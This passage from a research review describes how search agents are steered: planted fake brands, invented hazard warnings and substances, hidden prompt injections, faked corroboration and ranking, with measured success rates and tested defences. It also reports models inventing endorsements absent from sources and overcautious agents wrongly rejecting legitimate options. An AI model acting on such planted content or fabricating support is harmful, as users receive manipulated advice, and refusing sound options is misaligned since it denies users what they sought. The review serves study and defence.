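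*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) offers a possible explanation, based on questions that take a false claim for granted. Reasoning made models slightly more accurate overall, but they also recalled and built on arguments for a claim whether it was true or false. When questions presupposed a false claim most strongly, reasoning models failed to challenge it in 37 to 70 percent of cases. A model that reads three good reviews of an invented restaurant may likewise use its reasoning to justify recommending it.

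Models sometimes reasoned at length when they resisted a fake. In FORGE, the median length of a model's reasoning was 7,983 characters when it mentioned the fake and then rejected it, and 1,360 when it recommended the fake. Luo and Chen conclude that only sustained scrutiny catches a fake. But they did not control how long the models reasoned, so it's also possible that rejecting a well-reviewed restaurant simply takes more explaining.

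Dong and colleagues added one unreliable page to real search results for 300 test questions and found the opposite overall pattern. Across 17 models, those with reasoning tended to resist better. But the models also differed in age and training, and several of the agents could search again. Further searching greatly reduced harmful results. GPT-4.1-mini produced the harmful result in 90.5 percent of cases when it received one fixed set of search results, and in 57.4 percent when it worked as a deep-research agent. In another setup, it did so about 74 percent of the time when it could decide when to stop searching, but 36.7 percent when the researchers made it run nine searches. Reasoning may help an agent that can find contrary evidence but hurt if the agent can only think about the polluted pages.

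The SafeSearch rates are high partly because the researchers kept only cases in which the unreliable page had already misled a small model. Still, the page always came last in the list of results, where FORGE's altered pages had almost no effect. The advantage of first place may therefore depend on the model having several real alternatives to recommend. Many SafeSearch questions concerned recent or obscure matters, and the other results may have contained little about them.

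When models in FORGE recommended a fake, they often made it sound better than the altered pages did. For the screen-protector query, Claude Opus 4.7 listed the fake brand, Langyu, second and described it as "frequently recommended in V2EX-style technical communities", a reference to a Chinese technology forum. DeepSeek V4 Pro put it first and called it the king of value and reputation. None of the altered pages contained these claims. Across the benchmark, such phrases were 1.5 to 11 times as common in answers that recommended the fake as in answers that did not.

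Asking the agent for its reasons is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the model would have invented some of them. A seller can supply just a name in a favourable setting and leave the model to write the endorsement.

### Four defences and their costs

Luo and Chen tested four ways to stop models from recommending the fakes. The table gives average results with three altered pages. The figures for the prior filter and re-ranking cover only the six open-weights models.

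| Defence | How it works | Effect on fakes | Effect on real brands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical prompt | Tells the model to distrust unfamiliar brands that lack support from several independent sources | Adoption rises by 10.5 percentage points | Not measured |
| Prior filter | Allows only brands that the model also names without seeing any pages | Removes 95% | Removes 68% |
| Agreement filter | Allows only brands that appear on at least four of the ten pages | Removes 90% | Removes 63% |
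| Credibility re-ranking | Puts edited sites first, shops next and user-written pages last | Removes 17% | Removes none |

The sceptical prompt most harmed models that had been fairly resistant. It raised GPT-5.4's adoption rate from 21 to 51 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 40 to 84 percent. The six closed models got worse by an average of 24 percentage points, while the open-weights models improved by about 3. Luo and Chen suggest that the warning makes a model examine a name it would otherwise have passed over, much as reasoning does.

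The prompt's instruction to look for support from several sources may also have favoured the fake, which appeared on three of the ten pages. About half of the real brands that the models recommended appeared on fewer than three, so a model that followed the instruction literally would have had more reason to trust the fake than those brands.

The filters catch nearly all the fakes but discard about two thirds of what the user wanted. The prior filter removes much of the reason to search, since it blocks anything outside the model's existing knowledge. The agreement filter works at a threshold of four only because the experiment planted the fake on three pages. A seller who planted it on a fourth page would get through, and raising the threshold to five would remove 74 percent of the real recommendations.

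Re-ranking keeps every page, and it helped all six models, lowering their combined adoption rate from 50.4 to 42.1 percent. It prevented 219 fake recommendations but caused 106 new ones. FORGE altered the top three pages regardless of the type of site, so re-ranking sometimes moved an altered news article or brand website to the top. Re-ranking might work better in practice, because a real seller would find those pages much harder to alter than a forum thread.

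In SafeSearch, too, reminding the agent that some websites may be unreliable did little to reduce harmful results. Filtering out suspicious pages with a separate model before the agent read them roughly halved those results, though the filter caught only 44.2 percent of the unreliable pages. The same model, GPT-4.1-mini, could often identify a bad source when that was its only task, yet it relied on such sources when answering a question.

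Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, report a much larger improvement with a defence called GEO Defender. They trained a ranking model to demote pages rewritten to appeal to AI search, and gave the answering model written guidance on using its sources. Average attack success fell from 50.32 to 6.20 percent, while the answers kept 94.12 percent of their use of honest evidence. But these attacks changed the style of true pages without adding false claims. FORGE's name swap doesn't change a page's style, so a system that looks for rewriting would probably miss it. Such a system might also penalize an honest shop that had rewritten its pages to be clearer.

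### Claims an agent can check

FORGE gave models almost no evidence for checking whether content was fake. *Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) studied agents that sometimes had better evidence. These agents looked for security flaws in software, using a library of 8,651 articles by security researchers. The authors spent 30 to 60 minutes writing each false article and recorded whether the agent's plan came to depend on the false claim. Although these agents go on to act, they must first decide whether to believe what they have retrieved, just as an advisory agent must.

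Park and colleagues sort claims into three levels according to the evidence in front of the agent and the knowledge in the model:

- **Level 1:** The available evidence can confirm or refute the claim. An agent that has a program's source code, for example, can see whether a safety check exists. Adoption was close to zero.
- **Level 2:** The available evidence doesn't settle the question, but the model may know the answer. Adoption depended on the model. An older model accepted a false claim about the database software Redis, and Claude Opus 4.6 rejected it because it knew how that part of Redis worked.
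- **Level 3:** Neither the evidence nor the model's knowledge is enough, usually because the answer depends on how some outside component behaves when it runs. The agents adopted these claims almost every time.

In tests on 11 real software flaws, Opus 4.6 rejected false claims about three famous older ones, including Log4Shell. It adopted false claims about seven flaws that became public after its training data ended. The remaining case involved Redis.

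The perfect match between level and adoption is somewhat circular, because Park and colleagues assigned the levels for the recent flaws partly by looking at which claims the model adopted. They also kept correct articles from the agent in some tests, which makes the pattern less clear. But the contrast between famous and recent flaws doesn't depend on the levels, and it resembles the difference between phones and restaurants in FORGE.

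The same levels can be applied to everyday advice:

| Claim | What could refute it | Can a read-only agent check it? |
|---|---|---|
| A bottle holds 60 tablets and costs $12 | The maker's label and the shop's current price | Usually |
| A daily dose is safe for adults | Medical guidance, which the model may also know | Usually, if it looks |
| An independent laboratory tested this batch | The laboratory's own records | Only if the laboratory publishes them |
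| A new brand has helped many people sleep | A proper trial, which may not exist | No |
| A new restaurant serves excellent food | Eating there | No |

People often want advice on the last two kinds of question, for which an agent has only other people's opinions. Reading more pages can help if some of them are honest and independent. Otherwise the agent compares one unsupported text with another. The restriction that keeps a strictly read-only agent from doing damage also keeps it from checking some claims, for example by running a program, ordering a sample or booking a table.

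In one of Park and colleagues' tests, asking agents to sort claims by whether they could verify them cut adoption of five level 3 claims from 100 percent to approximately zero. The agents marked the claims as unverified and went back to the source code for a plan, without discovering that the claims were false. An agent choosing a restaurant has no source code to check, so the most it could do is tell the user that it can't confirm the reviews. Retrieving several sources also lowered adoption, but only when correct articles were available alongside the false one.

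### Evidence that agents don't use

Even when an agent can check a claim, it may not do so. *DRNoise* (2026) is a set of 100 research tasks in which scattered records are enough to work out the right answer. In one task, the agent must find which supplier held a valid safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The certificates and delivery records show that it was Brindle Components. The researchers left these records in place and added a short trade review that named a different company, Orison Fabrication.

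That one document overturned most correct answers. GPT-5.4 got 81.7 percent of the tasks right without the false documents and 15.7 percent with them. The four models that did well on the original tasks changed between 72.6 and 98.1 percent of their correct answers to the specific false one. GPT-5.4 retrieved at least one truthful record in every task, but it searched less when a ready-made answer was available, averaging 4.5 searches instead of 7.1.

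When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 every record along with the false summary, it answered 91 of the 100 tasks correctly. When it had to find the records itself, it failed mainly because it stopped searching too soon. In a few cases, it had already retrieved the records that disproved the false answer but gave that answer anyway.

The apparent source of the claim made some difference. When the claim appeared in a trade review, GPT-5.4 switched to the false answer in 84.0 percent of the tasks it had previously solved. The rate was 54.3 percent when the claim came from a hesitant, anonymous forum post, and 82.7 percent when it was presented as an official audit. A seller therefore doesn't need to imitate an authority, because an ordinary article works about as well.

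A general instruction to verify the evidence lowered the rate only from 84.0 to 69.1 percent. Instructions to check summaries against the underlying records lowered it to about 20 percent, but whoever wrote those instructions already knew what kind of false document to expect. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, likewise found that deep-research agents could adopt false conclusions from misleading documents, and that checks before and after the research reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. They recommend verifying evidence throughout the process, both when the agent adds it to its notes and when it writes its report.

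## How invented warnings steer a cautious agent

Most of the fake products described so far won their recommendations through praise. A dishonest seller can also publish a false warning that rival products are dangerous. Developers train models to keep users from harm, so an agent that believes the warning will drop good options on its own. Suppose the magnesium seller invents a report that rival brands contain a toxic residue. If the agent believes it, steering the man with insomnia away from those brands looks like good advice, and only the seller's brand is left.

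### Warnings and commands

A prompt injection differs because it gives the model a command. In an example from OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), an apartment listing contains a command to choose that listing regardless of what the user wants. Developers train models to give such commands less authority than the user's request, and they use filters to scan retrieved text for commands.

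A false review makes a claim about the world, which is what the user sent the agent to collect. Because the review contains no command, a filter could stop it only by detecting that the claim is untrue. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), filtering out even well-developed prompt injections becomes as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI's answer is to limit what a deceived agent can do, but this doesn't stop the agent from giving bad advice.

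Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, compared commands with false evidence. They hid text in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display and asked the models for advice on health, finance, law and consumer technology. Gemini 3 Flash recommended the attacker's choice in 1 of 44 answers when the hidden text was a command, and in 8 of 44 when it was false evidence written in the third person. Most of the other 12 models ignored both.

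Zendel, Levy and colleagues, whose retriever comparison appeared earlier, tested two commercial filters on false safety warnings written as reviews. The table shows how often agents chose the attacker's business without a filter and how much of the text each filter let through.

| Text | Attacker's business chosen, no filter | Passes ProtectAI | Passes Lakera Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| False safety warnings | 60.4% | 100% | 78% |
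| Commands | 66.0% | 54% | 16% |
| Genuine reviews | Not applicable | 100% | 92% |

Zendel and colleagues multiply these rates to estimate that the warnings would succeed 60.4 percent of the time behind ProtectAI's filter and 47.1 percent behind Lakera's, compared with 35.7 and 10.6 percent for commands. These estimates may be too low, because an attacker who plants several reviews needs only some of them to get through.

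### A substance that does not exist

*Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (Davidson, Šakota and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the seller's listing is true. The seller states that a product contains no "blizyester", a word the researchers made up to resemble polyester. An agent that doesn't know the word searches for it and finds pages the seller planted, which link blizyester to dementia. To protect the user, the agent ranks the one product advertised as free of blizyester above the others.

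The attack needs an invented term because a model would recognize a false claim about a familiar substance. An invented term is also a data void, so there are no legitimate pages about it to contradict the planted ones.

Davidson and colleagues tested the attack on beauty products, supplements, job advertisements and holiday rentals. In each trial, a model ranked seven listings, and the one in the middle of the list carried the true statement. They ran 250 trials for each model and kind of listing, combining five invented terms, five planted texts and ten samples of listings. They measured how often the altered listing reached the top two. Chance would put it there 29 percent of the time (2/7), but some listings are better than others, so they compared each result with a baseline from the same listings without the statement.

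Both Claude models (Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5) and Gemini 3.1 Pro moved the altered listing up for most kinds of listing. GPT 5.4, GPT 5.4 mini, the two Grok models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite mostly stayed near their baselines or fell below them. The averages across models therefore hide a sharp split:

| Kind of listing | True statement only | With planted text as a search result | With planted text from the user, before the listings |
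|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | 39% | 56% | 100% |
| Job advertisements | 40% | 50% | 93% |
| Holiday rentals | 41% | 46% | 71% |
| Supplements | 23% | 35% | 99% |

The true statement alone had little effect, and a search that returned nothing usually made no difference. The planted text caused the change. For rentals, the rise from 41 to 46 percent is within the margin of error.

The last column shows the results when the same text came from the user, which a seller can't normally arrange. Davidson and colleagues suggest that search results had less influence because developers train models to trust users more than tools. If so, a defence built against commands also partly protects against false evidence. Order matters too, since text from the user had less effect when it came after the listings.

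The researchers had supplied the search result themselves, so they ran another test to see whether models would look up the term on their own. Within each developer's family, the stronger model searched for it more often than the weaker one, and more reasoning generally increased the rate. The Claude models searched readily at both sizes. The models that planted results could steer were therefore also among the most likely to search. The true rates may be higher because each model could make only one search, but the prompts may have encouraged searching by asking the models to take whatever steps they needed to be confident about the listings.

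Nobody has yet measured the whole attack on the live web. The seller's pages would have to appear in the search results, and Guerra and colleagues found that this is far from certain even in a data void. Davidson and colleagues made little effort to write persuasive text, so a determined seller might do better at persuading the agent.

### Models that recognize the fake

The steered models could usually tell that the planted text was false when asked directly whether it was genuine. Grok 4.1 Fast called it fake in 80 percent of trials, and every other model did so in at least 98 percent. But the models rarely raised the issue while ranking. Claude Opus 4.8 raised it most often, in at most 10 percent of its answers for any kind of listing. In one answer, it called the text fabricated and still promoted the product.

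The beauty listings included full ingredient lists, so a model could check them for the invented substance. Opus 4.8 compared the claim with the listings in 60 percent of its answers. In one answer, it noted that none of the seven products contained the substance but still treated the explicit guarantee as "a meaningful reassurance".

The two GPT models resisted the statement mostly by ignoring it. They left it out of 94 to 100 percent of their answers about jobs and rentals, and GPT 5.4 once called it "confusing rather than reassuring". That protected users here, but a model that ignores such statements might also miss a true one, such as a promise that a food contains no nuts. The effect on rentals was weak partly because several models misread the invented terms, which sounded like protections for tenants, and marked a listing down for lacking them.

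An agent could instead distrust any term it doesn't recognize. Davidson and colleagues tested this by having models score how real various terms seemed from the name alone, then calculating how often a random real term would score above a random invented one. Guessing would give 50 percent. The rate was 98 to 100 percent for long-established terms, but only 56 to 71 percent for real terms that first appeared after the models' training data ended. An agent that dismissed every unfamiliar substance would therefore dismiss newly discovered hazards along with invented ones. Searching could confirm that a real substance exists, but searching for an invented one leads to the seller's pages.

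The sites that host the listings have little basis for intervening. Davidson and colleagues surveyed the policies of 15 marketplaces, job boards and rental sites. All require truthful claims, but a statement that a shirt contains no blizyester is truthful. None bans content designed to steer an AI agent. The researchers recommend such a ban, with spot checks, because working out what every listing might prompt an agent to look up would take too much effort.

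### Invented hazards in reviews

Zendel and colleagues studied a simpler attack that needs no invented substance. They wrote reviews that falsely reported safety hazards at established businesses and favoured a fictitious competitor. The experiment covered ten travel services, including taxis, diving centres and food tours, with 50 requests for each. For each service, an agent received one page of reviews and listings, and a quarter of the reviews were planted.

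Agents chose the fictitious business in 60.4 percent of queries when the page contained the false warnings. When reviews in the same positions accused the established businesses of unethical conduct, the rate was 8.2 percent. It was 6.8 percent with general praise for the fictitious business and 0.7 percent with nothing planted on the page. Reported dangers influenced the agents far more than a bad reputation did. In most cases where the warnings worked, the model explicitly ruled out an established business because of the hazard.

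However, detailed false comparisons of price and service worked better than warnings on four of the six models. Claude Haiku 4.5 is the exception that best fits the researchers' explanation. It chose the fictitious business in 9.3 percent of queries after such comparisons and 22.5 percent after warnings. It was the hardest model to persuade by other means, but its caution made it vulnerable to warnings.

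Success with warnings ranged from that 22.5 percent to 86.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The attacker could also succeed with much less than a quarter of the page. On a page of 120 jeep-tour reviews, 4 planted reviews succeeded in 74 percent of queries and 32 succeeded in 78 percent. That test used only two models, and the success rate for one of them was close to its maximum throughout.

Those agents received the planted reviews automatically. When Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had to answer from pages that a retriever selected, overall success depended heavily on how often the retriever picked a planted page:

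| Pages retrieved per query | BM25 (keywords) | Dense (embeddings) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1% |
| 3 | 57% | 1% |
| 5 | 50% | 31% |

With keyword search, retrieving five pages instead of three brought in planted reviews more often but made the attack less successful overall, probably because the extra clean pages diluted the warnings. When a planted page was retrieved, the model chose the fictitious business in roughly half to two thirds of queries.

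The researchers also put one poisoned page online and had four browser agents read it, 20 times for each kind of attack. Microsoft Edge with Copilot chose the fictitious business every time after the warnings and 20 percent of the time after commands. Perplexity's Comet chose it in 60 percent of trials after warnings and OpenAI's Codex browser in 20 percent, and neither followed the commands. Brave's assistant chose it every time under both attacks. One page and 20 trials can't give reliable rates for these products, but they show that the attack works outside a laboratory prompt.

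### Requiring independent support

Zendel and colleagues tested a simple defence that worked well. They instructed the agent to treat a safety claim as unverified if only a few of the sources make it or if the accounts closely resemble each other. The agent may mention an unverified claim, but it needs independent support before it rejects a business on safety grounds.

The test covered three models and three services, with 450 answers in each condition. The models chose the fictitious business in 3.6 percent of answers, down from 68.4 percent. The share fell to about 1 percent for Grok 4.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and to 8.7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The models still noticed the warnings almost every time, but they ruled out an established business in only 4.0 percent of answers, down from 90.9 percent.

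This result is far better than that of FORGE's sceptical prompt, perhaps because an agent that is still unsure here falls back on established businesses with many genuine reviews.

The instruction covers only safety claims, and the researchers tested it only against false warnings. It would not stop the detailed false comparisons that worked better than warnings on most models. The attacker also used the same reviews throughout, but a real attacker could adapt.

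### Planted corroboration

An attacker who knows the rule would try to supply the second source. Chen and colleagues varied the number of planted sources that appeared to agree on a recommendation. Gemini 3 Flash, the most easily misled model in their study, gave the attacker's recommendation in 39 percent of cases with one source, 55 percent with two and 77 percent with three. Repeating a single source made almost no difference.

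An attacker can also mislead agents more often by making planted pages look better supported, without adding more of them. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) promoted fake brands to ten models whose prompts warned them about poisoned content. When the pages made bare claims, the models endorsed the brand in 28.6 percent of the cases in which they had seen it. When the same number of pages added apparent test reports, certificates and customer ratings, the rate rose to 38.6 percent. The agents found independent evidence about the brand in about 17 percent of cases under both conditions, but that evidence changed their minds less often when the fake looked well supported.

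Both experiments planted praise, so they don't show how often a well-supported false hazard would get past Zendel and colleagues' rule, but they do show that agents mistake apparent agreement for real agreement. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found the same weakness with false claims about invented people. One news report persuaded the small model phi4 21 percent of the time, and three identical reprints from different outlets persuaded it 90 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76 percent of the claims after three identical reprints but none after a note explained that they came from one source. When the three reports used different wording, it accepted every claim, and the note lowered acceptance only to 36 percent.

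In practice, nobody attaches such a note, and it is hard to tell from a report's wording where it came from. A standard program for finding copies linked 92 percent of lightly edited reprints to their originals but none of 600 versions that language models had rewritten. An attacker can therefore easily make one invented hazard look like it was reported by several sources. Asking more agents doesn't solve the problem if they all read the same material. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), groups of agents with a shared feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, whether they voted or a judge model reviewed their answers.

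The rule still makes the attack harder, because several planted accounts have to reach the agent together. Review platforms could strengthen the rule by sharing what they know about their users, such as when an account opened and which businesses it has reviewed, because an agent usually sees only the page.

### What extra caution costs

Developers could respond to planted corroboration by making agents more suspicious in general, but suspicious agents also steer users away from good options. In Bi and colleagues' tests, the warning prompt made all ten models' answers less useful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never gave the attacker's recommendation in Chen and colleagues' main test. But when they asked it about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI assistant, it wrongly rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons in 8 of 10 cases, even though nothing had been planted.

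A rival can exploit an agent's caution about manipulation. In *The Injection Paradox*, Paeng (2026) hid a command to recommend a brand of earbuds in one of four documents about that brand. GPT-4o-mini then placed the brand in its top two recommendations 40 percent of the time, up from 17 percent. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rate fell from 54 to 8 percent, although the other three documents were clean. It fell to zero when the document with the command also contained extra promotional text, but was 28 percent when that document was replaced with one about another brand. A competitor who could plant such a command in a page about the brand might therefore remove the brand from Claude's recommendations. A filter that detects commands could catch this attack, but it would not catch a false review.

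The corroboration rule has a more serious drawback, because a true warning often comes from just one person at first. The first customer to notice contaminated air at a diving centre has nobody to confirm the report. Zendel and colleagues acknowledge that the rule would make the agent wait in such a case, but did not measure how often the agent would ignore a real hazard.

How readily an agent should act on a lone warning depends on how often such warnings are true and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If, hypothetically, 1 in 20 were true, an agent that acted on all of them would reject 19 sound businesses for each dangerous one it avoided. That would be too many if the danger were an overpriced tour, but probably acceptable if it were contaminated air, provided that the agent didn't send the customer to whoever planted the warning.

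The agent could partly avoid this choice by recommending the business and telling the user that one unconfirmed review reports a hazard. The rule allows this, and with the rule in place the models mentioned the hazard in 98.4 percent of cases. But that figure counts mentions in their reasoning, so a user who saw only the final recommendation might never have learned of the report.

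## How ranking and omission steer advice without false content

An agent can give skewed advice even when every page it reads is honest. Retrieval passes the model a few of many texts in a particular order, and whoever controls the selection or order can change the answer without writing any of the text. That may be a search provider, a platform that sorts its own listings, or an advertiser who pays for a high place. An honest seller whose clear, well-made page outranks the others can have the same effect.

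### Ten true reviews

Suppose ten people have bought the magnesium product and written honest reviews. Four slept better, three noticed no difference and three got stomach cramps. The agent receives only three of the ten reviews.

| How the three reach the agent | What they report | Advice that fits them |
|---|---|---|
| The shop lists its happiest customers first | Three people slept better | Buy it |
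| The agent sorts by lowest rating | Three people got cramps | Avoid it |
| A forum happens to show one of each kind | Better sleep, no difference, cramps | It may help, but watch for cramps |

There are 120 ways to pick three reviews from ten, and in only four of them did all three reviewers sleep better. A random draw would produce the first row about 3 percent of the time, but the shop can produce it every time. The agent's advice would still follow sensibly from the reviews it had read.

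### People reading ranked results

The best-known experiments on ranking tested people who read search results themselves. In a 2015 paper (attached to Epstein, 2023), Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson named the search engine manipulation effect, a shift in people's preferences towards whatever the top results favour.

The first participants were Americans who knew almost nothing about the two candidates in Australia's 2010 election, Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott. Each person said how they would vote, spent up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine, and then voted again. Everyone could open the same 30 real web pages, listed six to a screen. One group saw the pages that favoured Gillard first, another saw the pages that favoured Abbott first, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither.

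Epstein and Robertson reported the result as "vote manipulation power":

VMP = (x′ − x) / x

Here x and x′ are the numbers of people in the two biased groups who backed their group's favoured candidate before and after searching. Three laboratory experiments with 102 people each gave 48.4, 63.3 and 36.7 percent. An online experiment with 2,100 people gave 37.1 percent.

In the online experiment, the number of people supporting the favoured candidate rose from 701 to 961 out of 1,400, an increase of 18.6 percentage points. Comparing each group with the control group gives a cleaner measure. Gillard received 69.9 percent of the vote when the order favoured her, 53.9 percent in the control group and 32.6 percent when the order favoured Abbott. Order alone therefore shifted the vote by 16 to 21 percentage points, which is a large effect.

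The effect of biased rankings on voters' preferences was much smaller among people who knew the candidates. An experiment during India's 2014 election measured an effect of 10.6 percent among 2,150 undecided voters. In *Watching the watchers*, Katharina Zweig calculates that this amounts to 2 to 4 percent of voters, depending on the candidate. She objects that the measure adds the gains from rankings that favour different candidates, although a real manipulator would favour only one. With three candidates, the total could exceed 100 percent. The often-quoted claim that rankings can shift 80 percent of some groups rests on moderate Republicans, one of many subgroups the researchers examined, and examining enough small groups will produce an extreme figure by chance.

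In the online experiment, only 8.6 percent of participants showed any awareness of the bias, and the ranking influenced them at least as much as it influenced the rest. Epstein and Robertson acknowledge that their deliberately vague question probably missed some people who had noticed the bias, and that the ranking's effect might fade within hours.

Later studies from the same group found similar shifts. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, measured a shift of 39.0 percent with pages about the 2015 British election. A banner warning of the bias cut the shift to 22.1 percent, and labels on each result cut it to 13.8 percent. Only alternating results from the two sides removed the effect. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, found shifts of 17.8 to 30.9 percent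 on three topics unrelated to elections. The shift was equivalent to 12.6 percentage points on one of these topics, whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous.

An independent team, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), got a different result in *This Is Not What We Ordered*. They gave 364 people ten search results on a question such as whether zoos should exist, always five for and five against. Attitudes changed by about as much when one side held the top five places as when the two sides were mixed. The main measure recorded how far each person moved but not in which direction, so it could have missed a consistent push one way. Participants also read further down the list than searchers usually do. In the first of the 2015 experiments, all six results on the opening screen favoured the same candidate, so anyone who stopped there saw only one side.

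Draws and colleagues found some signs that people adopt the majority view among the results they open. *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) is consistent with this, since a biased order predicted a change of opinion only among people who had clicked on at least one link. Ranking may therefore steer people mainly by determining what they never read. The cut-off is stricter for an agent because a model that receives ten results cannot glance at the eleventh, as a person can, without searching again.

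### Position effects in shopping agents

Order can also matter among items that an agent sees at once. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They asked three models to choose one for a typical person. In 500 scenarios for each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, they shuffled the positions and randomly varied prices, ratings, review counts and labels. Because they randomized all of these, differences in quality between products can't explain the effect of position.

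They then fitted a standard model of choice. It gives each product *j* a score U, made up of separate contributions from its position, price, rating and so on, and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(j) = exp(U_j) / Σ exp(U_k)

The table applies their estimates to eight identical products. If position made no difference, each place would get 12.5 percent of choices and the top row 50 percent.

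| Model | Top row | Most chosen place | Least chosen place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% | Top row, second column: 27% | Bottom row, first column: 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | Top row, first column: 37% | Bottom row, third column: 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | Top row, third column: 20% | Bottom row, second column: 6% |

Moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and a price increase of about 17 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The platform's own "Overall Pick" label raised a product's chance of selection from 10 percent to between 19.9 and 42.6 percent, depending on the model.

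Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and the position effects persisted when the agents received a plain ranked list instead of a web page. But the effects varied between model versions. Gemini 2.5 Flash switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top between its preview and its official release, so a seller or platform that tuned a layout to one version could lose the benefit as soon as the model was updated.

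These models are now more than a year old, and studies from 2026 mostly find weaker position effects. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), hotels in second to fifth place lost only 2 to 4 percentage points compared with the first, averaged across models. Most models were nearly neutral, but Gemini 2.0 Flash favored the first hotel by about 26 points. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that position barely affected the accuracy of Gemini 3 Pro. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found that most models showed less position bias than people choosing from the same lists of songs.

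Newer models may have improved, but the tests also differ. Tang and colleagues used tasks with a correct answer, where order has less room to affect the result than in a choice among several decent toothpastes. Their models also remained sensitive to other cues. Claims such as "Sold 50k+ units", which can be true, cut accuracy on shopping tasks by 18.5 to 24.5 percentage points. Even a model with no position bias can recommend only from the options it receives.

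### A feed that learns from the agent

On social media, the selection can also depend on what the agent did earlier. In *The Like Trap*, Xing, He and Li (2026) studied agents that browse a feed for a user and "like" posts. Their simulated recommender scores a post by multiplying its similarity to the user's profile by the sum of 1 and its average similarity to the last five posts the agent liked.

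Suppose an attacker's post has a similarity of 0.70 to the profile and an ordinary post has 0.80, so the ordinary post ranks higher. Then the agent likes a few of the attacker's other posts, which have a similarity of 0.95 to the attacker's post and 0.60 to the ordinary one. If the ranking multiplies each post's profile similarity by one plus its similarity to the liked posts, the attacker's post now scores 0.70 × 1.95 = 1.37 and the ordinary one 0.80 × 1.60 = 1.28, so the attacker's post ranks higher.

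Xing and colleagues used this to lead agents away from a user's interests in five stages. They added 200 posts to a pool of 2,000. Posts in the first stage closely matched the user's profile, and those in each later stage matched it less. The agent saw ten posts per round for 400 rounds. On average, posts from the last stage filled half the feed after 179 to 247 rounds, depending on the model. This worked even though GPT-5.4 liked only 7 to 11 percent of the planted posts it saw.

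In a further test, the researchers ran the agent software OpenClaw and wiped its session after every round. The planted posts still took up a large part of the feed because the recommender kept the record of likes, so clearing an agent's memory doesn't undo this kind of steering.

The attacker wrote these posts and knew the user's biography. The simulation also left out the popularity and age of posts, which real feeds take into account. A strictly read-only agent couldn't like a post, because a like is a small write action. But many services record what a visitor opens, and a recommender that learned from those records could create a similar loop, though Xing and colleagues did not test this. The score doesn't depend on whether a post is true, so a chain of accurate posts could work just as well.

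### Where optimization becomes manipulation

Sellers have always tried to present true facts attractively, and buyers often benefit. Allouah and colleagues had a model rewrite one product's description to make a shopping agent more likely to choose it, and told the model not to invent features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the agent. Most rewrites had no significant effect, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points. The new text may have given the agent useful information, or it may only have suited that model's tendencies.

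Three common criteria for telling manipulation from fair persuasion are falsehood, concealment, and disregard for the user's own interest. All three are hard to apply to omission.

False claims are easier to police than ranking or omission, and the marketplace rules that Davidson and colleagues surveyed require claims to be truthful. But a shop that leaves out a review has made no claim. The omission misleads only if readers take the remaining reviews for a fair sample, which depends on how the shop presents them. Readers are more likely to assume this under a heading like "Customer reviews" than under "Reviews we love".

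Disclosure does not fully remedy concealment. In the mock shop, a "Sponsored" label lowered a product's chance of selection only from 10 percent to between 7.9 and 8.9 percent. With Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, an advertiser who bought a place in the top row would gain far more from the position than it lost from the label. Omissions are harder to disclose, since a full notice would have to list everything the ranking left out. Sometimes the skew is a side effect of an algorithm that no one designed to favour a particular seller, so there is no hidden intent to disclose.

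The most relevant criterion for judging ranking and omission is whether they serve the user's interest. A search engine removes spam for the user's benefit, whereas a shop that ranks complaints about stomach cramps low does so for its own. Less obvious cases require someone to decide what a fair selection would contain, which varies between users. For example, a buyer with a sensitive stomach needs the reviews about cramps more than other buyers do.

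Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured part of this effect by adding a sales message to one of two matched products and raising its price until models chose it only half the time. The price increase shows how much the message was worth. In one test, the first product's description said that 9 out of 10 buyers keep it, and the other's said that 1 out of 10 returns it. Both descriptions state the same fact, but the positive wording produced one of the largest premiums in the study. A claim about 10,000 satisfied customers, by contrast, may give the agent a real reason to choose a product.

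A workable way to distinguish honest optimization from manipulation is to ask whether a change to a page gives the agent a reason that the user would accept. A seller who states the dose clearly passes this test, but one who arranges products to exploit a model's tendency to choose products from a particular column is manipulating it, even if every word on the page is true. For omissions, the test is whether the missing material would have changed the advice, which nobody can judge without having that material.

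### Why fact-checking misses it

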